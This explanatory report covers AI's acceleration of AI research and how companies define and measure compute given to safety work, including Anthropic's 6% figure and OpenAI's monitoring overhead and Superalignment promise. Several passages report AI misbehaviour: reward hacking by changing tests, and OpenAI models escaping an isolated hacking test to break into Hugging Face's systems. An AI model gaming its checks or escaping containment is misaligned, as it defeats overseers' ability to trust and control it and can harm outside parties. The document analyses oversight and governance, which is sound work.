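Labour here includes the help researchers get from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one way to measure that help. By this measure, AI speeds up labour fourfold if the company would be equally happy without AI assistance but with each technical employee doing four hours of work in every hour. That work includes meetings and thinking as well as coding, so saying that AI speeds up labour fourfold is a much stronger claim than saying that staff write four times as much code.

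The formula may overstate what labour can do without more compute. Forethought asked its interviewees to imagine that each employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate. The formula predicts that this 900-fold increase in labour would make progress about 42 times as fast. The researchers guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and most of them said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. An exponent for labour between 0.1 and 0.44 would fit these guesses. Five people's guesses about an extreme scenario are weak evidence, and 30 copies of a person may be worth much less than one person working 30 times as fast. Still, the guesses suggest that compute becomes a tighter limit as labour grows, which a formula with fixed exponents can't capture.

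### The dispute over Anthropic's acceleration

This model is central to a dispute about how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

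METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that readers can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

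Tadepalli replied that this estimate gives compute too little credit. Suppose AI doubles what Anthropic's researchers can do. They then have more ideas ready to test, and in the formula an extra GPU-hour of R&D produces 46% more progress than before. If Anthropic can buy more compute at a constant price, it should do so until the benefit of another GPU-hour falls back to its old level, which happens when R&D compute has also doubled.

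Labour and compute then grow by the same factor, and Tadepalli divides the credit between them 55 to 45, in line with their exponents. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the reply. The calculation does not explain the other causes behind the remaining 20%.

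METR's public statements are consistent with this argument. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Tadepalli points out that this doesn't rule out faster growth in R&D compute as a whole. METR also saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli agrees, but thinks this is because Anthropic can add more R&D compute. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell what METR based its statement on.

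Tadepalli concedes that the assumption of a constant price for compute is probably false. Anthropic must either buy more chips or take them away from training and serving customers, and both become more expensive as it needs more. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold each time the amount of compute doubles. If costs rose that steeply, doubling labour would lead the company to add only about 23% more compute.

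Anthropic may also have been slow to move compute into research. For AI to deserve 80% of the credit, the company would need to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe because allocating compute is such an important part of running an AI company.

METR's figure could also hold if labour had more weight relative to compute, but Tadepalli thinks labour's exponent would have to be implausibly high, around 0.9. If companies spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, the evidence favours an exponent below 0.55, because Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute.

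Tadepalli's argument shows what Anthropic had reason to do, but there is little direct evidence of what it did. Compute can explain faster progress only if it grew faster than before, because its earlier growth already contributed to the earlier pace. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, and the reported figures suggest somewhat faster growth since 2025. That spending includes serving customers, so it doesn't show whether R&D compute also grew faster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company allocates its compute, but a single snapshot can't show how fast R&D compute has grown.

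The two sides may also mean different things by credit. In the formula, doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, doubling compute alone raises it by 37%, and doubling both raises it by 100%. The 17 points beyond the sum of the separate gains come only from increasing both. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had given its researchers more to test, none of the gain would have happened without AI, so it is reasonable to credit all of it to AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have reasoned this way. But if Anthropic had been unable to get more compute, progress would have risen by only 46%. Crediting AI with 80% could therefore be correct as an explanation of what started the acceleration, but misleading as a guide to what would slow it down.

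The dispute also affects how much AI must have sped up the work of Anthropic's researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI must have sped up labour four- to ninefold to double overall progress, or perhaps tenfold after allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, assumes that compute has not grown faster than before and gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. If R&D compute grew in step with labour, as Tadepalli supposes, a much smaller speed-up would be enough.

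In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, which is close to Cotra's figure. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them.

### What happens when ideas become cheap

AI agents reduce the time people spend preparing an experiment, but the experiment still needs chips. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another said only ideas and compute limited them now, not coding. In 2024, Forethought's interviewees said that coding time usually limits small experiments, so faster coding would lead to many more of them. One said the company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

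In the formula, if AI makes researchers four times as productive and R&D compute stays the same, an extra GPU-hour of R&D yields about 2.1 times as much progress as before. A company that uses that GPU-hour for something else, such as serving customers, therefore gives up about 2.1 times as much progress, even if customers pay the same price as before.

AI could also help companies learn more from each experiment. Forethought's interviewees suggested it could catch subtle bugs, watch experiments constantly and stop unpromising ones early. Some expected large gains from better experiment design, but others thought that researchers already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit further improvement. Greater efficiency would not necessarily reduce demand for compute. If a company learns twice as much from every GPU-hour, another GPU-hour becomes 37% more valuable under the formula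 because it produces more progress.

The agents also need compute to run, and this inference counts as R&D compute even though it replaces human labour. A company has to divide its chips between agents that produce ideas and experiments that test them. Forethought's scenario leaves out this trade-off because it assumes enough compute for both the AI workers and the usual experiments.

Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether a shortage of compute would eventually stop the acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated AI research with a fixed amount of compute and human labour, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Even if the acceleration can continue without more chips, companies have good reason to want them. One of Forethought's interviewees expected companies to put some of their AI workers on commercially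 valuable tasks to pay for more compute. But new chips take time to arrive, and until they do, more compute for experiments means less for final training runs, customers or safety research.

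## What counts as safety compute

A figure for how much compute an AI company gives to safety means little without a definition of safety work. Companies use the word "safety" for at least four activities: research on aligning or understanding models, safety training of a product, evaluations for dangerous abilities, and monitoring for misuse. These protect different people, and some also make the product better. The safety share also depends on whether a company divides safety compute by its R&D compute or by all its compute.

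### Four kinds of safety work

Alignment research looks for ways to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and interpretability research studies what happens inside them. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of the pace of AI development, counts both as safety research, along with testing and evaluation. Safety researchers use compute to train test models and run existing ones many times under different conditions. The results can help people well beyond the company's customers, especially if the company publishes them, and much of the benefit may come years later, with future models.

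Some alignment research also improves a company's products. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post by an alignment researcher, argues that the field needs ways to turn more compute into better intent-following, honesty and monitoring, and that no single idea will be enough. Customers will pay for a model that does what they ask and doesn't make things up, so companies have commercial reasons to do part of this research.

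Safety training changes the behaviour of a model that the company is about to release. Engineers might train it to refuse to help with weapons, or to take care when someone asks about the dose of a medicine. This benefits customers and the people they might otherwise harm, and it helps the company avoid scandals and lawsuits. It can make the product better or worse, because users like fewer bad answers but dislike refusals of harmless requests. Safety training is part of the final training run. If engineers mix safety examples with coding and mathematics examples in the same stage of post-training, there is no separate safety job whose GPU-hours they could count.

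Evaluations for dangerous abilities test what a model could do if someone misused it or if people lost control of it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists among these abilities knowledge relevant to cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, along with psychological manipulation, AI research and autonomy. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety evaluation" to mean a test of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm. The two kinds of test can give very different results, because a model may know a lot about dangerous viruses and still refuse every request for help making one.

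Evaluations mainly benefit the public and the people who decide whether to release a model. They don't improve the product directly, but Anthropic uses the results of its safety evaluations to choose what the next round of safety training should focus on. The amount of compute an evaluation needs depends on the method. The Frontier Model Forum describes one method in which a developer checks whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model that the developer already considered safe enough to release. This can take much less compute than a thorough attempt to draw out everything the new model can do. Thorough attempts also carry a risk, because methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could, according to *The Singapore Consensus*, be sensitive to share.

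People disagree about whether running general capability benchmarks should count as safety compute. In the online discussion *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, one participant argues that companies and governments need an accurate picture of how well models can do AI research, because automated research could speed up progress or even get out of control. But a benchmark also gives developers a score to improve, and the same test run can inform both a safety decision and a choice between two training methods.

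Monitors and misuse filters check what customers do with a released model. They mostly protect people who aren't customers, such as the victims of hacking. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) mentions a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted, in which attackers used the company's coding tool against roughly thirty organisations. Ordinary customers get little direct benefit from monitoring and occasionally lose time when a filter blocks a harmless request. The compute needed for monitoring grows with the number of conversations, regardless of the research budget.

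Better monitoring can use less compute. Zhang and colleagues describe a method in which the model that has just answered a customer also briefly assesses whether the conversation was harmful. The model still has its intermediate calculations for the conversation in memory, so it doesn't need to process the text again. A separate classifier has to read all of a 10,000-token conversation, while self-assessment might add only about 100 tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would still produce about 10,000 false alarms, so Anthropic uses the method as one layer among several.

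### Classifying work by team, purpose or effect

The simplest way to measure safety compute is to count all the compute that a company's safety teams use. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI development, would have companies log an owner for every R&D job. With such a log, anyone can add up a team's GPU-hours without understanding its experiments, and two people should get the same total. But the total depends on how the company organises its teams. If it moves its post-training engineers into the safety department, its measured safety compute rises even though every job stays the same.

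Another method classifies research by its purpose. A comment on the forum post *defining alignment research* proposes that research counts as alignment when its goals "are primarily about how to make AIs aligned". The best argument for this test is that when a company assigns chips to an experiment, nobody knows what it will find, but the researchers know why they want to run it. Their purpose also guides what they try next. And safety research still counts under this test if it happens to have other uses.

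This test can give different results for the same work, depending on how people describe it. Suppose two teams each train a coding agent to stop reporting unfinished work as finished, using the same data and the same number of chips, and end up with equally good agents. If one team calls this honesty research and the other calls it reliability engineering, only the first team's compute counts as safety. If a company wants to report a high safety share, its staff have a reason to prefer the first description. Outsiders often have even less information than a project description would give them. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort 378 publications from three companies by their titles alone.

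The remaining method classifies compute by whether the work makes models more capable, regardless of its label. Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if the work has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This makes sense for people who want to know how fast a company can advance, since relabeling an experiment doesn't change what it contributes.

Work that doesn't improve capabilities isn't necessarily safety work. A failed experiment that teaches nobody anything has no effect on capabilities, but it doesn't make anyone safer either. Counting only work that doesn't improve capabilities also excludes some of the most useful safety work, such as honesty training that makes a product more reliable. A company that wanted a high safety share under this test might favour research with little connection to its products, which could do little to make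 those products safer.

Under a stricter definition, research counts as safety only if it has a safety purpose and adds little to capabilities. This excludes failed capability experiments and reliability work relabeled as safety. It also gives the smallest figures for safety compute, and whoever applies it still has to decide how much capability gain to allow.

### The Westover and Sheffield definition

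In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (November 2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield propose a definition of the term for use in laws or voluntary commitments that limit how much compute companies use to make AI more capable. They set three aims for the definition. First, a substantial cut in the compute for these activities should substantially slow AI progress. Second, this should remain true even if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the limit. Third, the definition should be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how to apply it, even when they disagree about how much a particular project helps capabilities.

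A very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity, would achieve all three aims. Westover and Sheffield give two reasons to exempt some work, even though this makes the definition more complicated. Companies could use their remaining compute to improve safety, and they could keep giving outsiders access to their models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. The exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If these prove too hard to judge, the proposal would count one or both as capabilities activities.

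The definition is designed to count too much as capability work rather than too little. Suppose a company describes a project of 5 units of compute as safety research, and a reviewer can't tell whether that is right. If the reviewer wrongly counts it as capability research, the company has to drop the project or make room for it under the limit. If the reviewer wrongly accepts it as safety research, the company does 5 units of capability research outside the limit. It also learns which description works, and may use the same one for 50 units next time. For people who want to slow AI progress, the second mistake is worse. The drawback of this definition is that companies have less reason to do safety research with uses in their products, because it counts towards the limit just as ordinary capability research does.

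Westover and Sheffield also consider it unimportant how the definition treats activities that use very little compute. This makes sense only if "very little" refers to an activity's total compute. A company shouldn't be able to exempt its ablations just because each one is small.

Classifying compute still takes judgement, especially about what "narrow" means. Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that the boundaries are too fuzzy for any classification to capture exactly which activities will improve capabilities. Dean and Larsen's definitions overlap, because they count work with "any" positive effect on capabilities as capability work but define non-capabilities R&D as work with "minimal" effects of this kind. A project with a small but real benefit fits both. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't pass off work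 with large capability effects as something else. They propose that AI systems and people classify the jobs together, though outsiders might not be able to check the result.

Neither proposal is designed to measure safety compute, and not all compute outside the capability total goes to safety. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example disclosure, capability work takes 66% of all compute, serving customers takes 19%, and 7% is idle chips. Only the remaining 8% has much to do with safety, split evenly between R&D with minimal capability effects and classifiers that check for misuse. That 8% may leave out valuable safety work, because any project that also improves capabilities is counted in the 66%.

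### Hard cases

**Learning from human feedback.** A scoring model learns from people's comparisons of answers, and the company uses its scores to train the main model. People may favour an answer because it politely refuses to help with a crime, or because it explains algebra more clearly. If 10% of the comparisons concern harmful requests, a company might assign 10% of the compute to safety, but that split is somewhat arbitrary because a single scoring model learns from all of them. Judging the work by its effect also gives no clear answer. Human feedback makes a model much more useful, but this may partly come from drawing out abilities it already had, and a company could argue that the work is narrow product development. A reviewer who counts doubtful cases as capability research would reject that argument.

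**Interpretability work that speeds up training.** Suppose a researcher studying how a model stores facts finds that a tenth of the network does almost nothing. Engineers leave that part out of the next model, which makes training 5% cheaper. The original study counts as safety research when classified by team or by purpose. When classified by effect, it became capability research once the engineers used it, perhaps a year after the company had published its figures. A practical rule would keep counting the original study as safety research and count the engineers' follow-up tests as capability research. This keeps past figures stable, but it hides how much safety compute contributed to the speed-up.

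Such side effects matter when setting the safety share in advance. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that must choose a constant division of compute before it knows how well safety research will work. In the cases Gan tested, choosing early does little harm if safety research doesn't also advance capabilities. If it does, the side effects change the delays and lost services for customers under each division, so the regulator has more to gain from learning about these effects before it decides.

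**Training against reward hacking.** Reward hacking means that a model gets a high score in training without doing the task properly, for example by changing the tests that check its code. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* lists it among the alignment problems that remain unsolved. Training against it has a safety purpose, since a model that learns to cheat its tests may not be trustworthy in more important work. But people who buy a coding agent also want code that works, and reinforcement learning produces more capable models when high scores reflect real success. This training therefore counts as capability research under the effect test. A company could try to separate measuring how often models cheat from training them not to, but the two are hard to separate because engineers can use a good cheating detector to improve the scoring in the next training run.

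An AI agent that runs interpretability experiments for safety research uses compute for its own inference as well as for the experiments. It seems reasonable to count both as safety compute, but not the compute that trained the agent, because the same agent can also do capability research. Dean and Larsen propose that companies record which R&D jobs each agent starts, which would help them assign its inference to the right project. These records would help less if the agent spent a week building software that makes every kind of experiment easier to run.

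Better agents may also help capability research more than safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times as fast before safety research does, mainly because capability research has clearer measures of success and depends more on engineering. The forecast is based on about a week's work and a model that its author calls highly uncertain. But if it is right, a company that develops research agents for safety work will speed up its capability research first, which is a good reason to classify that development as capability research, whatever its stated purpose.

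### One company, three safety shares

An invented company uses 100 units of compute in a year, measured in GPU-hours on identical chips.

| Use of compute | Units | Part of R&D? |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 43 | No |
| Capability research and most of the final training runs | 40 | Yes |
| Safety training of released models, by the product team | 6 | Yes |
| Monitors and misuse filters, by an operations team | 4 | No |
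| Work against reward hacking, by the safety team | 2 | Yes |
| Interpretability research with no known use in products, by the safety team | 1 | Yes |
| Evaluations for dangerous abilities, by the safety team | 1 | Yes |
| Idle chips | 3 | No |

R&D compute comes to 50 units. The company can calculate its safety share in several ways.

| Definition of safety compute | Units | Share of all compute | Share of R&D compute |
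|---|---|---|---|
| R&D with a safety purpose and little effect on capabilities | 2 | **2%** | 4% |
| R&D by the safety team | 4 | 4% | **8%** |
| All R&D with a safety purpose | 10 | 10% | **20%** |
| All R&D with a safety purpose, plus monitors and filters | 14 | 14% | Not valid |

The company could truthfully report 2%, 8% or 20%. The narrowest definition includes only interpretability and the evaluations. Counting by team adds the work against reward hacking, and counting by purpose also adds safety training. Moving from the narrowest definition to the broadest multiplies the share by five, and dividing by R&D compute instead of all compute doubles it, which accounts for the tenfold difference between 2% and 20%.

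The last share in the table would be 28% (14 units divided by 50), but it is not valid because the 14 units include monitors and filters, which are not counted in the 50 units of R&D.

If the company had promised 20% of its compute to safety, it could claim to have already kept the promise by using the broad definition and counting only R&D compute in the total. Under the narrowest definition, with all compute in the total, it would need to use 20 units for safety, ten times what it uses now.

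The company could also change its figures by reorganizing its teams, even if the work stayed the same. If the safety team took over safety training from the product team, safety's share of R&D compute, counted by team, would rise from 8% to 20%. If the people who work to reduce reward hacking moved to the product team instead, the share would fall to 4%.

Even a clearly defined share measures only how much compute goes to safety, not how much safety results. Suppose the company could do the same monitoring with 1 unit instead of 4, perhaps by having models assess their own conversations, and used the other 3 units to serve customers. Its broadest safety share would fall from 14% to 11% of all compute, although customers and the public would be no less safe.

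Publishing the separate lines of the ledger would give outsiders more information than any single share. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests that companies could report compute for AI R&D, safety R&D and serving customers separately. With only those three categories, the invented company would still have to decide where to put its 6 units of safety training and 2 units of work against reward hacking. Those 8 units are four times the 2 units that count as safety under every definition in the table.

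## How much compute safety work receives

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. This self-reported figure is probably the most direct public evidence of how much compute a leading AI developer gives to safety. A month earlier OpenAI had announced a figure of about 20%, but that was the overhead of monitoring certain work, so the two can't be compared.

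### Anthropic's measurement

The 6% comes from Anthropic's September 17 post on tracking AI development inside companies. The post appeared days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic proposed measuring how much of AI R&D AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate compute. It included compute partly because it considers compute one of the easiest inputs to verify, which would help if companies agreed to slow down. Anthropic expects its own numbers to change if there is such an agreement.

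Anthropic used a narrow definition of safety work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, the company left out the compute for its safety classifiers and any work that improves both capabilities and safety. Anthropic therefore calls the 6% a conservative estimate.

The excluded work could be large, because it probably includes most honesty training and work against reward hacking. If a tenth of the other 94% of R&D compute went to such work, counting it would raise the safety share to about 15%. On the other hand, mistakes in sorting jobs could have made the reported share too high. The news coverage describes the exclusions but not how Anthropic sorted individual jobs.

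News reports disagree about what a second figure from the same week, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as the share of AI R&D compute that went to AI-driven research. IT之家 gives it as the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety. If EconoTimes is right, the 12% doesn't measure safety work. If IT之家 is right, safety's share of AI-driven research compute is twice its 6% share of R&D compute overall. AI-driven research could then use at most half of R&D compute, because 12% of more than half would exceed the 6% that safety receives in total.

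Both accounts give the same 6% figure, but EconoTimes' version seems to fit the rest of the post better. EconoTimes also mentions that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, which would require knowing that share. IT之家's version would also be a little surprising, given the forecast that research agents will speed up capability research before safety research.

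If AI-driven research did take 12% of R&D compute, that would be smaller than its estimated share of the work. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, based on about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records. The two percentages may not be directly comparable, however, because a task that takes up a lot of a researcher's time may need very little compute.

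### How far to trust the 6%

A single week may not represent the whole year, because the balance of work can change. For example, a hypothetical company gives safety work 6% of its R&D compute in 40 weeks of the year and 15% in the 12 weeks before major releases, when it tests new models for dangerous abilities. Safety's share for the year is about 8%, so a measurement from an ordinary week would be slightly too low, and one from just before a release would be almost twice the true figure.

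Anthropic also chose the week, wrote the definition and did the counting. It has a reputation for safety to protect and could probably have reported a much larger share by using a broad definition, so the low figure is some reason to think it didn't choose its method to look good. Outsiders can't yet check the number, although Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data. It describes its metrics as prototypes and acknowledges that comparisons between companies would need a common method.

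Anthropic's 6% matches the hypothetical disclosure in Dean and Larsen's proposal, where R&D with minimal capability effects is also about 6% of all R&D. The match doesn't confirm Anthropic's figure, because Dean and Larsen made up their numbers for illustration two months after Anthropic published its own, and they may have had the 6% in mind.

Anthropic warns that the share doesn't measure its overall safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Researchers can often study an existing model without training a new one. But final training runs explain little of the low share. They took 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending at the three companies for which outside estimates exist. If Anthropic is similar, excluding its final runs would raise the safety share to only about 7 or 8%. Nearly all the remaining compute would go to experiments that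 Anthropic doesn't count as safety work.

### As a share of all compute

Anthropic also uses much of its compute to serve customers, so safety research takes a smaller share of the total. Epoch AI's estimates put R&D at about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, which gives

6% × 60% = 3.6%

This calculation combines a figure from one week in July 2026 with spending from 2025. It also mixes units, because the 60% is a share of dollars while Anthropic probably counted some form of chip time. And the split between R&D and customers has probably changed, since Anthropic's inference costs fell relative to its revenue in 2026. Safety research took 2.4% of all compute if R&D's share was 40%, and 4.5% if it was 75%. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of 2% to 5%.

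Safety compute can grow substantially in absolute terms while remaining a small part of the total. A 3.6% share of Anthropic's $9.863 billion compute and infrastructure expense for the third quarter of 2026 would be about $355 million, or roughly four fifths of what the company spent on all its compute in 2023. This estimate is very rough because it treats one week as typical of the quarter and the whole expense as compute.

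The 3.6% figure excludes the safety classifiers, which a broader definition of safety work would include. If the classifiers used as much compute as safety research does, as in Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example, the total would double.

### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The company then found early signs that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. After these events, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on August 18.

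Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI started using a new monitoring system for its riskiest work, which adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them for weaknesses. It kept its largest planned training run on hold.

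It isn't clear exactly which jobs count as the riskiest. The surrounding measures mostly concern OpenAI's own research, but the company also promised not to bill customers for the overhead, which suggests the system covers some of their use too. OpenAI's post has a section on expanding chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. If the new system does this, the high overhead makes sense, because reading long reasoning takes a lot of inference.

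The 20% is therefore a surcharge on certain jobs. If a job needs 100 GPU-hours and monitoring adds 20, monitoring takes a sixth of the 120 GPU-hours, or about 17%. Its share of the company's total compute also depends on how much work the system covers. If the covered jobs made up a fraction c of all compute before monitoring began, then

monitoring's share of all compute = 0.2c ÷ (1 + 0.2c)

| Compute that the system covers | Monitoring's share of all compute |
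|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 16.7% |

Monitoring would reach 6% of OpenAI's total compute only if the system covered about a third of that compute. Even then, the figure would not be comparable with Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of R&D compute and includes safety research. OpenAI's figure counts only monitoring, while Anthropic's leaves out at least some of its monitoring. A company could devote a lot of compute to safety research and very little to monitoring, or the reverse.

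Anthropic also monitors its own agents. IT之家 reports that one system checks their actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews completed actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to human reviewers. Monitoring on this scale probably takes a lot of compute, but it is unclear whether the 6% includes any of it.

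OpenAI's two-week pause raises a different problem with measuring safety by its share of compute. Suppose a company uses 6 of its 100 units of R&D compute for safety research, then stops a 20-unit training run because the run seems dangerous. If it leaves the chips idle, safety research rises to 7.5% of the compute in use, although the amount of research hasn't changed. If it gives the 20 units to less risky capability experiments, the share stays at 6%. Neither figure reflects the safety benefit of stopping the run, which might be greater than that of all the research.

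### Companies without a figure

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers don't seem to have published what share of their compute goes to safety work, though a figure could appear in a filing or technical report. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published this figure for its current research either, although its former Superalignment team reportedly received 1 to 2% of the company's compute.

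Even if Google DeepMind or Meta published how much compute it used for safety, safety's share of its compute would be hard to calculate because there is no firm total for either company. MiniMax and Z.ai have disclosed how much they spent on R&D compute, so they would only need to add how much of that went to safety and what they count as safety work.

Without such figures, people often judge companies by what they publish, how many safety staff they employ or how experts grade them. These measures can be informative, but none is a good guide to how much compute safety work receives.

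### Counting publications

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work concerned safety, and counted a publication as safety research if that probability rounded up to one. In the curves Finke fitted to each company's results, safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The three companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the data don't support a firm ranking.

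Part of the decline at Anthropic may be due to Finke leaving out its separate alignment blog. A reader pointed out that many of the company's safety posts appear only there. Google DeepMind's share may be too low because it publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its Gemini models, and all of this counts as non-safety work.

Secrecy distorts the figures for all three companies. Finke expected successful capability research to become public after about six months, but a commenter replied that the leading companies rarely share research that improves their best models. Companies are often more willing to publish safety research, so safety can make up a much larger share of their published research than of all the research they do.

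Even a complete list of a company's research would be a poor guide to how it divides its compute, because a small project counts as much as a large one. If a company published ten interpretability papers that each used 1,000 GPU-hours and one paper about a pre-training experiment that used a million, safety would make up 91% of the papers but about 1% of the compute.

### Counting staff

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, looks at employees instead and writes that the people who focus on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred at most. By this rough estimate, investment in safety roles looks tiny next to what companies spend on making their systems more powerful.

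That comparison would make almost any research team look small. Because AI companies spend more on R&D compute than on staff, capability researchers' salaries would also look small beside the cost of building more powerful models. A fairer comparison would be between the numbers of safety and capability researchers.

Comparing staff counts wouldn't give the safety share of compute, because some researchers use far more compute than others. If a tenth of a company's researchers work on safety and each uses a quarter as much compute as a colleague in capability research, safety work receives less than 3% of the researchers' compute. Staff counts can also miss engineers on product teams who do safety training as part of a broader job. As AI agents take over more of the research, it will become even harder to estimate how many chips a team uses from the number of people on it.

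### Expert grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators include tests for dangerous abilities, protection for whistleblowers and technical safety research. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and survey answers up to June 3, 2026. Seven experts then graded the companies in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their scores. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

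None of the 37 indicators measures the share of compute that goes to safety. Ten of them concern information sharing, so a company could improve its grade by publishing more about its models and policies without giving safety researchers any more compute. A company could also double the compute for its unpublished safety research, and the experts might never find out. Anthropic's score of 2.66 is about twice Meta's 1.32, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic gives safety twice as much compute.

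Finke called an earlier edition of the index a much better version of the publication count. The index is a better guide to how responsibly companies behave, but only the publication count is meant to measure how a company divides its research.

Grades and staff counts are more useful for spotting implausible claims. The index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, though xAI had not answered the survey, so they had to rely on public material. If xAI announced that a fifth of its R&D compute went to safety, that finding would be a good reason to ask what the company had counted as safety work.

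## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. This is probably the best-known compute commitment (a public promise to give a stated amount or share of compute to a purpose). Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team at the centre of the plan, and people familiar with the team's work told journalists that it had never received anything close to a fifth. OpenAI replied that it was keeping the promise. The dispute is hard to settle because OpenAI never said exactly how much compute it owed, to whom or by when.

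### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a blog post that was also a job advertisement. The post announced a team called Superalignment, led by OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment Jan Leike. OpenAI aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans, within four years, and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over that period. It described the new team as its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute. It said this work was in addition to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and reduce risks such as misuse.

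The phrase "secured to date" limits the promise a great deal. In *24*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2023) asked Leike that same month whether OpenAI would keep to the same proportion as it bought more compute. Leike said that depended on how things went, and that the phrase covered all the compute OpenAI had access to at the time or had already ordered. He added that the team might need much less than the promised amount, or might need more and have to ask for it.

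Filan also asked why OpenAI had chosen 20% rather than 5% or 80%. Leike wanted a number large enough to show that the company was serious. People could doubt that OpenAI would deliver a much larger share, because it also needed a lot of compute to train its leading models.

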